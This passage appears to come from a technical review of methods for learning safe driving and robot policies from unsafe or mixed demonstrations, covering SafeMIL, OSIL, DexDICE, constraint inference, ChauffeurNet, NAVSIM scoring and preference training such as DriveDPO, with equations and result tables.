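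These scores measure how well a robot did its task, not how safely, and most of the "bad" runs were only random or mediocre. In four of the datasets, the bad runs were human demonstrations of tasks with a robot hand, which were less skilled than the expert's but not dangerous. The experiments therefore show that ContraDICE can use poor runs to learn to do a task well. UNIQ's experiments are better evidence about avoiding harm, because they measured cost.

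The results also relied on settings that differed between tasks, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 and $\beta$ from 3 to 30. Hoang and colleagues describe performance as stable over a wide range of $\beta$, but on one hopping task the score was 8 at $\beta = 10$ and 94 at $\beta = 30$. Researchers can run both policies in a simulator and keep the better one, but doing the same with a car or a patient would mean trying the worse policy too. Jang and colleagues made this point when they designed SafeDICE to set the bad share automatically.

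### Wrong labels and good actions in bad runs

The UNIQ experiments assumed correct labels. The simulator calculated the cost of every run, so there were no disagreements like the one among the three specialists over urinary catheters.

A reviewer's consistent prejudice against a correct manoeuvre does more damage than carelessness. Suppose a reviewer builds the bad set from 180 truly bad records and 40 false alarms. If the false alarms are a random sample of good driving, they dilute the bad set, and the policy's safe lane changes behind the lorry rise from 17% to 25%, while unsafe changes remain rare, at about 0.03%. If all 40 false alarms are safe lane changes that looked odd to the reviewer, safe changes fall from 17% to 9%. Several reviewers with the same prejudice would not catch the error.

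Labels for whole runs create a similar problem even when they are correct. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions. The classifier can partly correct for this, because good driving is also common in the log and so gets a low density ratio. It is less effective for good actions that happen mostly in bad runs. Hard braking after cutting in may prevent a crash, but it will appear often in the bad set and rarely elsewhere. A policy that moves away from everything typical of bad runs could learn to avoid the braking as well as the cutting in.

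Clipping each bad demonstration to the few dangerous seconds would reduce the problem but would require more labelling. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, instead starts from whole risky runs, because it is often hard to specify a safety penalty for each step. *DexDICE*, by Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), uses safe demonstrations to mark out a region that the policy must not leave.

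## Learning costs, constraints and safe regions from demonstrations

Training a policy to move away from bad behaviour doesn't specify how far it should move. An alternative is to infer from demonstrations which actions are unsafe, then train the policy to do the task as well as it can without them.

### Separating cost from reward

Researchers usually state this as a constrained decision problem. Each pair of situation and action has a reward $r(s,a)$ for doing the task and a separate cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero or positive. The policy should solve

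$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

If every unsafe lane change has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, $b$ is roughly the number of unsafe lane changes the designer will accept per trip. A faster trip cannot make up for exceeding this limit, though it could if the designer had only set a penalty for each unsafe lane change.

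However, the limit applies to an average. Ignoring the discount, $b = 0.1$ allows a policy to make one unsafe lane change on every tenth trip or ten on every hundredth. Only $b = 0$ prohibits costly actions, because costs cannot be negative and their average is therefore zero only if the policy never takes such an action.

Driving logs contain no rewards or costs, so an engineer using this formulation has to estimate the cost from the available labels, which often apply to whole drives.

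### SafeMIL: from bad runs to costly steps

SafeMIL uses a small set of runs labelled bad and a larger unlabelled log to train a network $\hat c(s,a)$ that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. Individual steps have no labels, so the only training signal is that bad runs should have a higher total cost than runs from the log.

Comparing single runs is unreliable, because a run from the log may be just as bad. SafeMIL therefore compares groups, which machine-learning researchers call bags. It draws $K$ runs from each dataset and gives each bag $B$ the average estimated cost of its runs:

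$$S(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

Training then minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{S(B_{\text{bad}})}}{e^{S(B_{\text{bad}})} + e^{S(B_{\text{log}})}}$$

The loss falls from 0.69 when the two bags score the same to 0.13 when the bad bag scores two points higher, so training raises the cost of steps that are common in bad runs and rare in the log. Ordinary lane keeping appears in both bags, so its effects mostly cancel.

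Burnwal and colleagues justify the bags with a calculation. If a share $p$ of the runs in the log is good, a bag of $K$ runs contains at least one good run with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 5\%$ and their usual bag size of 128, this probability is 99.9%. They conclude that the bad bag will have a higher cost with the same probability, but this holds only if all bad runs have about the same cost. In their simulated two-legged walker data, the average cost was 325 for bad runs and 12 for good ones. A single good run among 128 would lower the bag's average by less than 1%, and ordinary variation between bad runs could easily hide that difference. Large bags help mainly by averaging out such variation when the log contains plenty of good runs.

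In the last step, SafeMIL trains a policy to imitate the logged runs, weighting each run by $\exp(-\text{estimated cost}/\beta)$. The researchers set $\beta = 0.5$, so a run whose estimated cost is two points higher than another's gets about one fifty-fifth of the other's weight.

The tests used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones for each of six simulated robots. Three robots had to obey a speed limit and three had to move around hazards. The table shows how much more cost each policy incurred per run than a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC is a competing method that also learns by ranking bad runs below unlabelled ones, but without bags.

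| Task | Cloning the log | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Goal, hazards | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Circle, hazards | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Button, hazards | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the speed-limit tasks, and it kept at least 95% of the best rival's return on two of the three. Its results on the hazard tasks are less convincing. On Point-Circle its safety cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC, and on Point-Button it did slightly worse than imitating the logged data. Burnwal and colleagues summarise the results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival. That figure is a ratio of differences from a reference policy, so it would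 change with a different reference, and it is not very informative about Point-Button, where the differences are negative.

As with UNIQ, policies learned to avoid speeding more easily than hazards. The tests measured how the final policies behaved, not whether SafeMIL had assigned the cost to the right steps. In a driving log, SafeMIL could still assign the cost to the hard braking that follows a cut-in rather than to the cut-in itself.

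### OSIL: counting the costs that come later

An action can be harmless in itself but lead to harm later. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) therefore adds a second network, $Q_c(s,a)$, which estimates the total future cost of an action. For example, if entering a closing gap has zero cost now but leads to a cost of 0.9 twenty steps later, its future cost is $0.9 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.74$ with a discount factor of 0.99.

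OSIL learns the cost of each step from pairs of short segments, one from a bad run and one from the log, using the same kind of ranking loss as SafeMIL. An extra loss term gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. This made the policies safer on five of the six tasks. It may suit driving less well, because five steps of a log recorded ten times a second last only half a second, and a dangerous swerve and the correction after it could get similar representations.

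The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

where $s_0$ is a starting situation. The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second penalises expected future cost. Cloning stands in for the unknown reward, on the assumption that the people or systems in the log did the task well. Burnwal and colleagues support this with a theorem: a policy $\pi$ close to the log's policy $\pi_U$ cannot earn much less than it. If $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any one action changes the expected return, the loss is at most

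$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi_U,\pi)}$$

The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of only 0.01, it allows a loss of $20\epsilon$.

The training loss no longer contains the limit $b$. OSIL adjusts $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the policy chooses actions with a higher estimated cost than those in the log, but the designer still sets its overall scale. $\alpha$ therefore penalizes risk without forbidding it. A designer could not set a meaningful limit anyway, because the ranking loss determines only which runs cost more than others, so an estimated cost of 3 does not correspond to any number of near-misses.

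OSIL ran on the same six tasks, with logs in which costs ranged from low to high. Averaged over the tasks, its policies were nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best rival's. Burnwal and colleagues found that its estimated costs for whole runs matched the true costs well on three tasks and partly on the others.

They also replaced some of the bad runs on Point-Circle with ordinary runs from the log. OSIL still outperformed the methods it was compared with when 20% of the labels were wrong, though it became less safe as the errors increased.

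A more serious failure occurred on two tasks where the unsafe runs also earned low reward. Neither OSIL nor any rival method learned a safe policy from them. There are many ways to do a task badly, and 50 runs cannot cover them all. For driving, this suggests that recordings of otherwise competent drivers who cut in too closely would be more useful than recordings of people who drove badly in every way.

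### DexDICE: copying fast drivers where careful ones have been

Safe demonstrations can define the permitted region directly. A company might have recordings of careful drivers who are slow and of fast drivers who take risks, but few of anyone who is both fast and safe. Seo and colleagues designed DexDICE for this situation. It copies the fast drivers, but only in situations and actions that also occur among the careful ones:

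$$\min_d D_{KL}(d \,\|\, d^P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d^S)$$

Here $d$ is the policy's visitation distribution, and $d^P$ and $d^S$ are those of the high-performing and safe demonstrations. The support of a distribution, written supp, is the set of pairs with probability above zero. A support constraint therefore limits which pairs the policy may visit but not how often it visits them.

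The usual alternative adds $\alpha D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^S)$ to the loss to penalise the policy for differing from the safe demonstrations. To illustrate the difference, suppose careful drivers behind a slow lorry nearly always wait and never change lanes unsafely, but classifier errors make their measured rate of unsafe changes 0.1%.

| | Wait | Safe change | Unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast drivers | 20% | 50% | 30% |
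| Careful drivers, as estimated | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Policy with penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 63.9% | 33.5% | 2.6% |
| Policy with penalty, $\alpha = 4$ | 82.6% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Policy with support constraint | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0% |

A stronger penalty makes the unsafe change rarer, but it also makes the policy copy the careful drivers' habit of waiting. The support constraint removes the unsafe change and leaves the fast drivers' preference between the other two actions unchanged. (This penalty would also rule out the unsafe change if its estimated rate were exactly zero, but estimates from neural networks rarely are.)

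DexDICE uses a classifier to estimate the density ratio between the safe demonstrations and an unlabelled log. It treats any pair whose ratio is below a cut-off as outside the region and therefore forbidden. It sets the cut-off to reject just under a chosen share $\kappa$ of the safe demonstrations' own pairs. The main tests used $\kappa = 0.01$.

The method forbids whatever the careful drivers did not do, including things they never needed to do. If none of them had to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, or swerve in an emergency, both actions lie outside the safe region. A designer would have to deliberately collect safe demonstrations of these exceptions.

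### What the safety theorem requires

Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy confined to the estimated region never enters the unsafe one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Every pair in the safe demonstrations really is safe.
- The pairs that set the cut-off are independent samples of the safe demonstrators' behaviour.
- The classifier's error is no larger than some $\varepsilon$ anywhere, and pairs well inside the safe region score more than $2\varepsilon$.
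- The policy visits only pairs that can occur in the log, and none of them more than a fixed number of times as often.
- The rejected share $\kappa$ is larger than $\kappa_0 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of safe pairs and $\kappa_0$ is the share of them that even a perfect classifier would score low.

The last condition is hard to meet. For 95% confidence and $\kappa = 0.01$, $n$ must exceed 18,444 even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. With the ten safe runs in the main tests, each run would need more than 1,844 steps. All of these steps would also have to be independent of one another, but consecutive steps in a run are far from independent.

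The main tests also didn't meet the first condition. Seo and colleagues counted a run as safe if its total cost stayed below a threshold of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. A run could therefore include many steps that incurred a cost and still enter the safe set. The theorem explains why the method should work with clean data, but it doesn't guarantee the results of these experiments.

The trained policy also differs from the ideal one. Training enforces the region through a multiplier $\lambda$, which multiplies the weight of pairs inside it by $e^\lambda$. This factor is finite (about 148 for $\lambda = 5$), so pairs outside the region keep some weight. The final policy also spreads its probability around its preferred action in a bell curve, which never reaches zero.

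Seo and colleagues found that, across six tasks, the trained policy's actions fell outside the estimated region in 14.88% of steps on average, and in 38% for a simulated running robot. They then added a filter that nudges each proposed action back towards the region before the robot carries it out. This cut the average to 0.88%, reduced the cost by about a fifth and lowered the return by only 4%. The filter cannot always succeed, because a robot may reach a situation where no action lies inside the region.

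### DexDICE on 38 tasks and a real robot

The main comparison covered 38 simulated tasks, including nine in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Each algorithm received ten safe runs, ten high-performing runs and the full log. A policy passed a task if its average cost stayed within the limit, so individual runs could still exceed the limit. The table averages the reported returns over all tasks, on a scale where 1 is the best run in the data. DemoDICE-S replaces the support constraint with a penalty for differing from the safe demonstrations.

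| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average return | Tasks on which it was the best safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high-performing runs | 5 of 38 | 0.55 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 of 38 | 0.32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 0.45 | 19 |

The penalty produced safe policies on slightly more tasks than the support constraint did, but those policies performed less well. On the nine driving tasks, DemoDICE-S stayed within the limit on all nine with an average return of 0.33, while DexDICE did so on seven with an average return of 0.50. For a car, the higher performance would not justify exceeding the limit on two tasks in nine.

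SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour, leaving gaps for the policy to exploit. SafeDICE learned from unsafe runs and DexDICE from safe ones, so the comparison isn't direct. Still, the result is consistent with how the two approaches treat behaviour missing from their demonstrations, which SafeDICE may leave unpunished but DexDICE forbids. FISOR, an algorithm that received the true cost of every step, stayed within the limit on 34 tasks, so good cost labels are still valuable when they are available.

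DexDICE was also tested on a real wheeled robot. An operator used a joystick to drive it past two obstacles 114 times, including ten deliberately aggressive runs and ten deliberately cautious ones. The trained policy then reached the goal in all ten trials, in 16.9 seconds on average, and never came within 65 cm of an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious runs took 36.0 seconds when it succeeded, failed twice and spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle.

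The clone's violations show that copying safe drivers does not always produce safe driving, because errors compound. DexDICE's perfect record is encouraging, but it covers only ten trials, all in the same arena. A robot that fails a quarter of its trials would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Inferring the limits that drivers keep

Some limits are unwritten, such as the minimum gap that drivers keep. They choose it to suit the weather, the traffic and local custom, and few could state it in metres. Researchers use inverse constrained reinforcement learning to try to infer such limits from behaviour. They assume the reward is known and work out what the demonstrators must have been avoiding. For example, if going faster earns more reward and nobody exceeds a certain speed, there is probably a speed limit. Researchers have also applied this method to patient records.

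Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard form. A network $\phi(s,a)$ estimates how permissible each action is, from 0 to 1. The probability of a run $\tau$ is then

$$p(\tau) \propto e^{r(\tau)} \prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Training alternates between finding a policy that earns high reward under the current $\phi$ and lowering $\phi$ for whatever that policy does more often than the demonstrators. The algorithm aims to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrators' behaviour, so, unlike DexDICE, it permits an action that earns no reward even if no demonstrator took it.

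The approach has two drawbacks for driving. First, someone has to write the reward, which imitation learning was meant to avoid. If the reward is unknown, a slow driver may be obeying a limit or may not be in a hurry. Second, the algorithm has to test its unfinished policies by running them, so it needs a simulator.

Liu and colleagues built part of their benchmark on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. In this traffic, a simulated car had to drive no faster than 40 m/s (144 km/h) in one task and stay at least 20 metres from other cars in the other. For demonstrations, Liu and colleagues trained artificial drivers to obey these limits and recorded them, normally leaving out any run that broke one. They did not use the drivers in highD as demonstrators because nobody knows which limits those drivers were following, so nobody could check whether an algorithm had found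 them.

The benchmark can therefore test whether an algorithm recovers a rule from drivers who obey it in realistically moving traffic, but not whether the rule is a good one. Under the stopping formula described earlier, a car following another at 40 m/s needs a 40-metre gap if its driver takes one second to react. An algorithm that recovered the 20-metre limit perfectly would allow the car to follow at half that distance.

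### When the demonstrators break the rule

All these methods assume that someone obeyed the constraint. DexDICE assumes that the safe demonstrators did, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that everyone in the data did. Recorded traffic offers little support for this assumption. About a quarter of the lane changes at the two merging roads studied by Esterle and colleagues left too little room.

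If $\phi$ can only be 0 or 1, a single violation is enough to discard a constraint, because a forbidden action would have had no chance of appearing in the data. A graded $\phi$ is more forgiving. Suppose a driver can either merge safely or cut in, and cutting in earns one extra unit of reward. Without any constraint, the model predicts that 73% of drivers would cut in. If a share $q$ of them actually do, the best fit (up to a maximum of 1) is

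$$\phi(\text{cut in}) = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{-1}$$

| Drivers who cut in | Fitted $\phi$ | Inferred cost, $1-\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 73% or more | 1 | 0 |

When a quarter of drivers cut in, the algorithm still infers a high cost. But a policy that follows the fitted model will cut in 25% of the time, as a clone would. To do better, the designer has to forbid actions based on their inferred cost, for example every action with a cost above 0.5. Cutting in would then stay forbidden until 58% of drivers did it.

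The cut-off depends on the assumed reward. If the designer assumed that cutting in gained the driver nothing, the same rule would stop working once a third of drivers did it. The problem is worse at stop signs, because if 99.5% of drivers roll through them, as Tesla's software chief said, the algorithm would infer no constraint against doing so unless the assumed reward for it exceeded 5.3 units.

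DexDICE has a similar problem when its safe demonstrations include unsafe ones. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it rejects less than 1% of the safe set's pairs, so if 5% of those pairs are unsafe, at least four fifths of the unsafe ones stay inside the permitted region. In a simulated task where Seo and colleagues replaced some of 200 safe runs with unsafe ones, both DexDICE and DemoDICE-S kept their cost low under moderate contamination. Most steps in an unsafe run are harmless, which may partly explain this result. A larger $\kappa$ gives more protection but shrinks the region, and performance fell at the highest values.

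Later methods mostly address uncertainty about the constraint rather than disobedience. Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, VICRL, estimates a distribution for $\phi$ at each pair instead of a single value. An estimate of 0.2 might have a standard deviation of 0.12 where data are scarce and 0.04 where they are plentiful, so a designer can see which constraints to trust.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level. It then either returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one, or reports that it needs more demonstrations. This helps protect against errors from a small sample. It won't help if drivers routinely break the rule, because more records of the same drivers would only make the wrong constraint look better supported.

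Another variant, ICSDICE, infers costs from recorded data without running new trials, which removes one obstacle to using the approach for driving. But it assumes that the safe demonstrators perform as well as the constraint allows, so it can infer a constraint where they were only being ordinarily cautious. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, it broke the cost limit on 22 of the 38 tasks even though it was given the true rewards.

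### Giving the system the rule

Where a rule is already written down, there is no need to infer it from people who may not follow it. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, combined learning from demonstrations with rules that the designer supplies. Their method estimates the reward that best explains the demonstrator's choices, then learns the value of each action while masking the ones that break a rule:

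$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a' \in \text{allowed}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The driver then takes the allowed action with the highest value. Because the maximum covers only allowed actions, the system also takes the rule into account when planning. With a filter added only after training, a car might speed up behind a lorry to squeeze into a gap, and the filter would block the move only after the car had sped up.

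They tested the method on lane changes in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where it learned to drive competently from the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations. Masking gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero in the trained policy, which neither a penalty nor weighted cloning can do. Masking is easiest when the car chooses from a short list of actions, such as staying in its lane or moving left or right. For continuous steering, the system would have to search for an allowed action, as DexDICE's filter does.

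The designer must also make sure at least one action is always allowed. A car boxed in on a motorway may have no option that keeps every required gap, so the designer has to rank the mask's rules by priority. Even so, for stop signs and red lights, a written rule is a better starting point than a constraint inferred from traffic. Demonstrations are more useful for showing how to drive smoothly while following the rule.

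## Unsafe trajectories in the training of driving planners

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Developers often train planners on curated logs of careful driving, which contain little bad behaviour to copy but also few failures to learn from. Each scene shows one path that worked, but not which paths half a metre away would have clipped a parked van. Developers can fill this gap with negative trajectories, which are driven, simulated or constructed paths that the planner learns to reject.

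### Synthetic mistakes in ChauffeurNet

For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had about 30 million examples of expert driving at Waymo, equal to roughly 60 days of driving, and none contained a collision. A planner that only imitated these examples sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or drove into it.

The researchers created the mistakes missing from the driving log by altering recorded paths. Their planner worked from a top-down drawing of the road, so they could move the car without faking camera images. They shifted the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point to the original destination. They deliberately kept altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road.

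They then added a penalty for overlapping with other road users:

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point in the drawing, $O(x,y)$ is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ and $H$ are the drawing's width and height. A similar penalty applies to leaving the road. In unaltered examples, the recorded path never overlaps anything, so the penalty is almost zero once the planner has learned to stay near that path, but it remains active in examples with altered paths.

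But the imitation loss still rewards the planner for copying the altered path, even when that path runs into a parked van. Bansal and colleagues gave altered examples a tenth of the normal weight. In their final version, they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of all examples, so that training on those examples ignored what the driver had done. This version collided in 10% of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. The other versions collided about half the time, including those trained with the altered paths and the penalties. Halving the weight of the imitation loss throughout training did not help on this test.

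The 10% is two of 20 runs, and in some of the 20 the car started too fast for any driver to get round safely. The final version also had a new fault. When it came up quickly behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues later ran it on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they did not publish a collision rate.

Their tests also showed that judging planners by how well they predict human driving can be misleading. On 10,000 recorded examples, the planner trained by imitation alone predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version, although it drove much worse.

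### Where the failures come from

Besides random shifts, negative trajectories can come from takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control from a self-driving system. The record can contain both what the system was about to do and what the person did instead. *SpanVLA*, a planner from 2026, learns from real takeovers to avoid typical bad behaviour and to recover from it.

Takeover data is rarely public, so *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) staged takeovers in the driving simulator CARLA. A rule-based driver with perfect knowledge of the scene took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the planner's by more than a fixed amount. The steering rule can flag harmless differences. The recordings cover only the takeover, so they miss any mistake a few seconds earlier that made it necessary.

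*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let partly trained systems drive in simulation until their mistakes had consequences, while an expert system recorded what it would have done at every step. The planner could then learn both where a mistake leads and how to recover from it, though only to the extent that simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

Crash reports describe real failures in words. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, collected about 1,400 of them from NHTSA. Because the reports have no camera images to train a planner on, the researchers used them when a decision had to be made. Their system searches the reports and ordinary driving logs for situations like the current one, then gives the closest matches to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model. The model judges whether a proposed action is unsafe, safe but not what a sensible driver would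 choose, or reasonable. The researchers tested it on 1,275 actions that people had labelled, 425 of each kind.

| Records the model could consult | Reasonable actions it recognised | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With the crash reports, the model rejected fewer reasonable actions but missed half of the unsafe ones, up from 28% without any records. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the absence of a similar crash in the search results as evidence of safety. With only 1,400 reports, the search will often find no similar crash. The improvement does not justify the added risk in a safety check, because wrongly rejecting a reasonable action usually causes a delay of a few seconds, while missing a dangerous one can kill someone. A slower version that also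 considered alternative actions reduced the share of unsafe actions it labeled reasonable from 36% to 24%.

Developers can also search ordinary logs for near-misses or construct unsafe paths around the recorded one.

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | The rejected action and a better one | The original mistake may have come earlier |
| Failures staged in simulation | The consequences, with expert corrections | Simulated traffic |
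| Crash reports | Real crashes and their causes | No sensor data |
| Near-misses in logs | Real driving with sensor data | Depends on the threshold, and shows no better action |
| Constructed paths | Many unsafe paths close to a good one | Nobody drove them, so a program must judge them |

### The NAVSIM score

Much of the research on constructed paths uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, to judge them. It has about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a program simulates the car following it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original version of the score is

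$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress along the route, $TTC$ tests time to collision, and $C$ measures comfort. Each score runs from 0 to 1, though researchers usually report it out of 100.

A safe, comfortable path with 80% progress scores $(4+5+2)/12 = 0.92$. A path that makes full progress but hits another car has $NC = 0$, so its whole score is zero. If avoiding collisions were instead a term in the average, with a weight of 5, the second path could fail both safety tests and still score $(5+2)/17 = 0.41$.

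Multiplying by $NC$ therefore works like a prohibition within a single scene, but when scores are averaged across scenes, higher scores in other scenes can offset a crash. A planner that scores 0.90 in every test scene has an average of 0.90. A planner that crashes in 2% of scenes and scores 0.92 in the others has an average of 0.902, so it ranks higher despite crashing 240 times. The separate collision figure is thus a better measure of safety than the overall score.

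### Preference training in DriveDPO

A planner trained by imitation can easily miss the danger in a path close to a good one. Suppose a driver brakes and stops two metres behind a lorry. A predicted path that ends three metres further on hits the lorry, while one that ends three metres short is only cautious. Squared error penalises both paths equally, as Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO*.

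Their remedy is preference training, which gives the planner two paths for the same scene and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers developed the method they used, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for language models. It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

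Here $a_w$ is the preferred path, $a_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the policy frozen before this stage. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. At the start, the policy equals its frozen copy, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred path's probability and divides the rejected path's by ten, the bracket rises to about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in DriveDPO, the loss falls to 0.55.

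Weighted cloning makes a bad action rare only by giving other actions more weight, while this loss lowers the bad action's probability directly. But the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two paths relative to each other. If the preferred path became half as likely as before and the rejected path a tenth as likely, the loss would still fall, to 0.62, and the lost probability could go to a third path that nobody had judged. Shang and colleagues limit this risk by penalising large changes to the policy and continuing the previous stage's training at the same time.

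That previous stage already uses negative information. DriveDPO chooses among 8,192 standard paths, and this stage trains it towards a target that combines each path's closeness to the human's with its rule-based NAVSIM score. The target uses the logarithm of the score, so a path that scores zero gets a target probability of zero. Training on the combined target gave an average NAVSIM score of 88.8, compared with 82.5 for human paths alone and 87.2 for the rules alone. The rules alone also led to more at-fault collisions than human paths alone, with an $NC$ of 95.3 against 97.6.

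For the preference stage, the policy proposes 1,024 paths per scene. The preferred path is the one with the best combined score, and the researchers tried three ways to choose the rejected one. They counted a path as unsafe if its NAVSIM score was below 0.3.

| Rejected path | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| None (no preference training) | 88.8 |
| The path with the worst combined score | 89.3 |
| The unsafe path closest to the preferred one | 89.7 |
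| The unsafe path closest to the human's | 90.0 |

Paths that look like good driving but fail are therefore the most useful to reject, although the differences are small. With the best choice, $NC$ rose from 97.9 to 98.5. At least 180 of the 12,000 test scenes would still have ended in an at-fault collision, compared with about 250 before.

TakeAD uses a variant of the same loss, with the rule-based driver's action as the preferred one and the planner's own as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues compared this with imitating the rule-based driver's takeovers on 220 simulated routes, where success meant finishing on time without a violation. After one round of training, imitation raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%, preference training raised it to 33.2%, and doing both raised it to 34.9%. Repeated rounds raised it to 40.8%. Rejected actions are therefore useful even when the planner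 can also copy a correction. The rule-based driver itself succeeded on 83.5% of the routes, so the planner had learned only part of its skill.

### Safer versions of risky paths in SafeAlign-VLA

In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for negative examples in the recorded driving itself. Their planner is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text as input and produces written reasoning and a path. They marked a recorded path as negative if its time to collision fell below two seconds at any point in the next four seconds. This flagged about 35,000 of NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples.

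A third is a surprisingly large share for curated driving. NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan, where Kurenkov and colleagues' two-second test flagged 0.00% of road users after rounding. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers may have calculated time to collision differently, and taking the lowest value over four seconds catches more cases. But the human drivers in NAVSIM's test set scored 100% on the benchmark's time-to-collision test. Many of the 35,000 negatives are therefore probably ordinary driving in close traffic.

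For each negative example, Tian and colleagues constructed a safer path for the same scene. A program generated several ways of speeding up or slowing down along the lane and kept the one with the highest NAVSIM score. This method suits cases where the driver braked too late, but it is less suitable for unsafe lane changes, because the program varies only the speed and cannot construct a path in which the car abandons the manoeuvre and waits for a larger gap.

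The model learns first from ordinary safe driving, and then from an equal mix of safe scenes and corrections, which use the pairs. In a correction, the input includes the risky path and a written analysis of what was wrong with it, and the model has to produce the safer path. The model therefore gets information from the risky path without ever being rewarded for copying it.

In the second stage, the planner proposes a group of paths for each scene, and a program scores them on safety, progress and their distance from the risky path. A path's advantage $A$ is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. This technique is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each path $\tau$ then contributes one of two losses:

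$$\begin{cases} A \cdot \text{Huber}(\tau, \tau_{\text{safe}}) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ |A| \cdot \max(0,\; m - d(\tau, \tau_{\text{risky}})) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

The first line pulls better-than-average paths towards the safer path. (The Huber loss is a squared error that grows more slowly for large deviations.) The second line pushes worse-than-average paths away from the risky one until they are a distance $m$ from it. This limit keeps the planner from being pushed into extreme behaviour. It also means that a path more than $m$ from the risky one gets no push, even if it is bad for some other reason.

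| Training | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 98.2 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| With risky and safer pairs | 98.8 | 98.4 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| With standard GRPO added | 98.4 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.5 |
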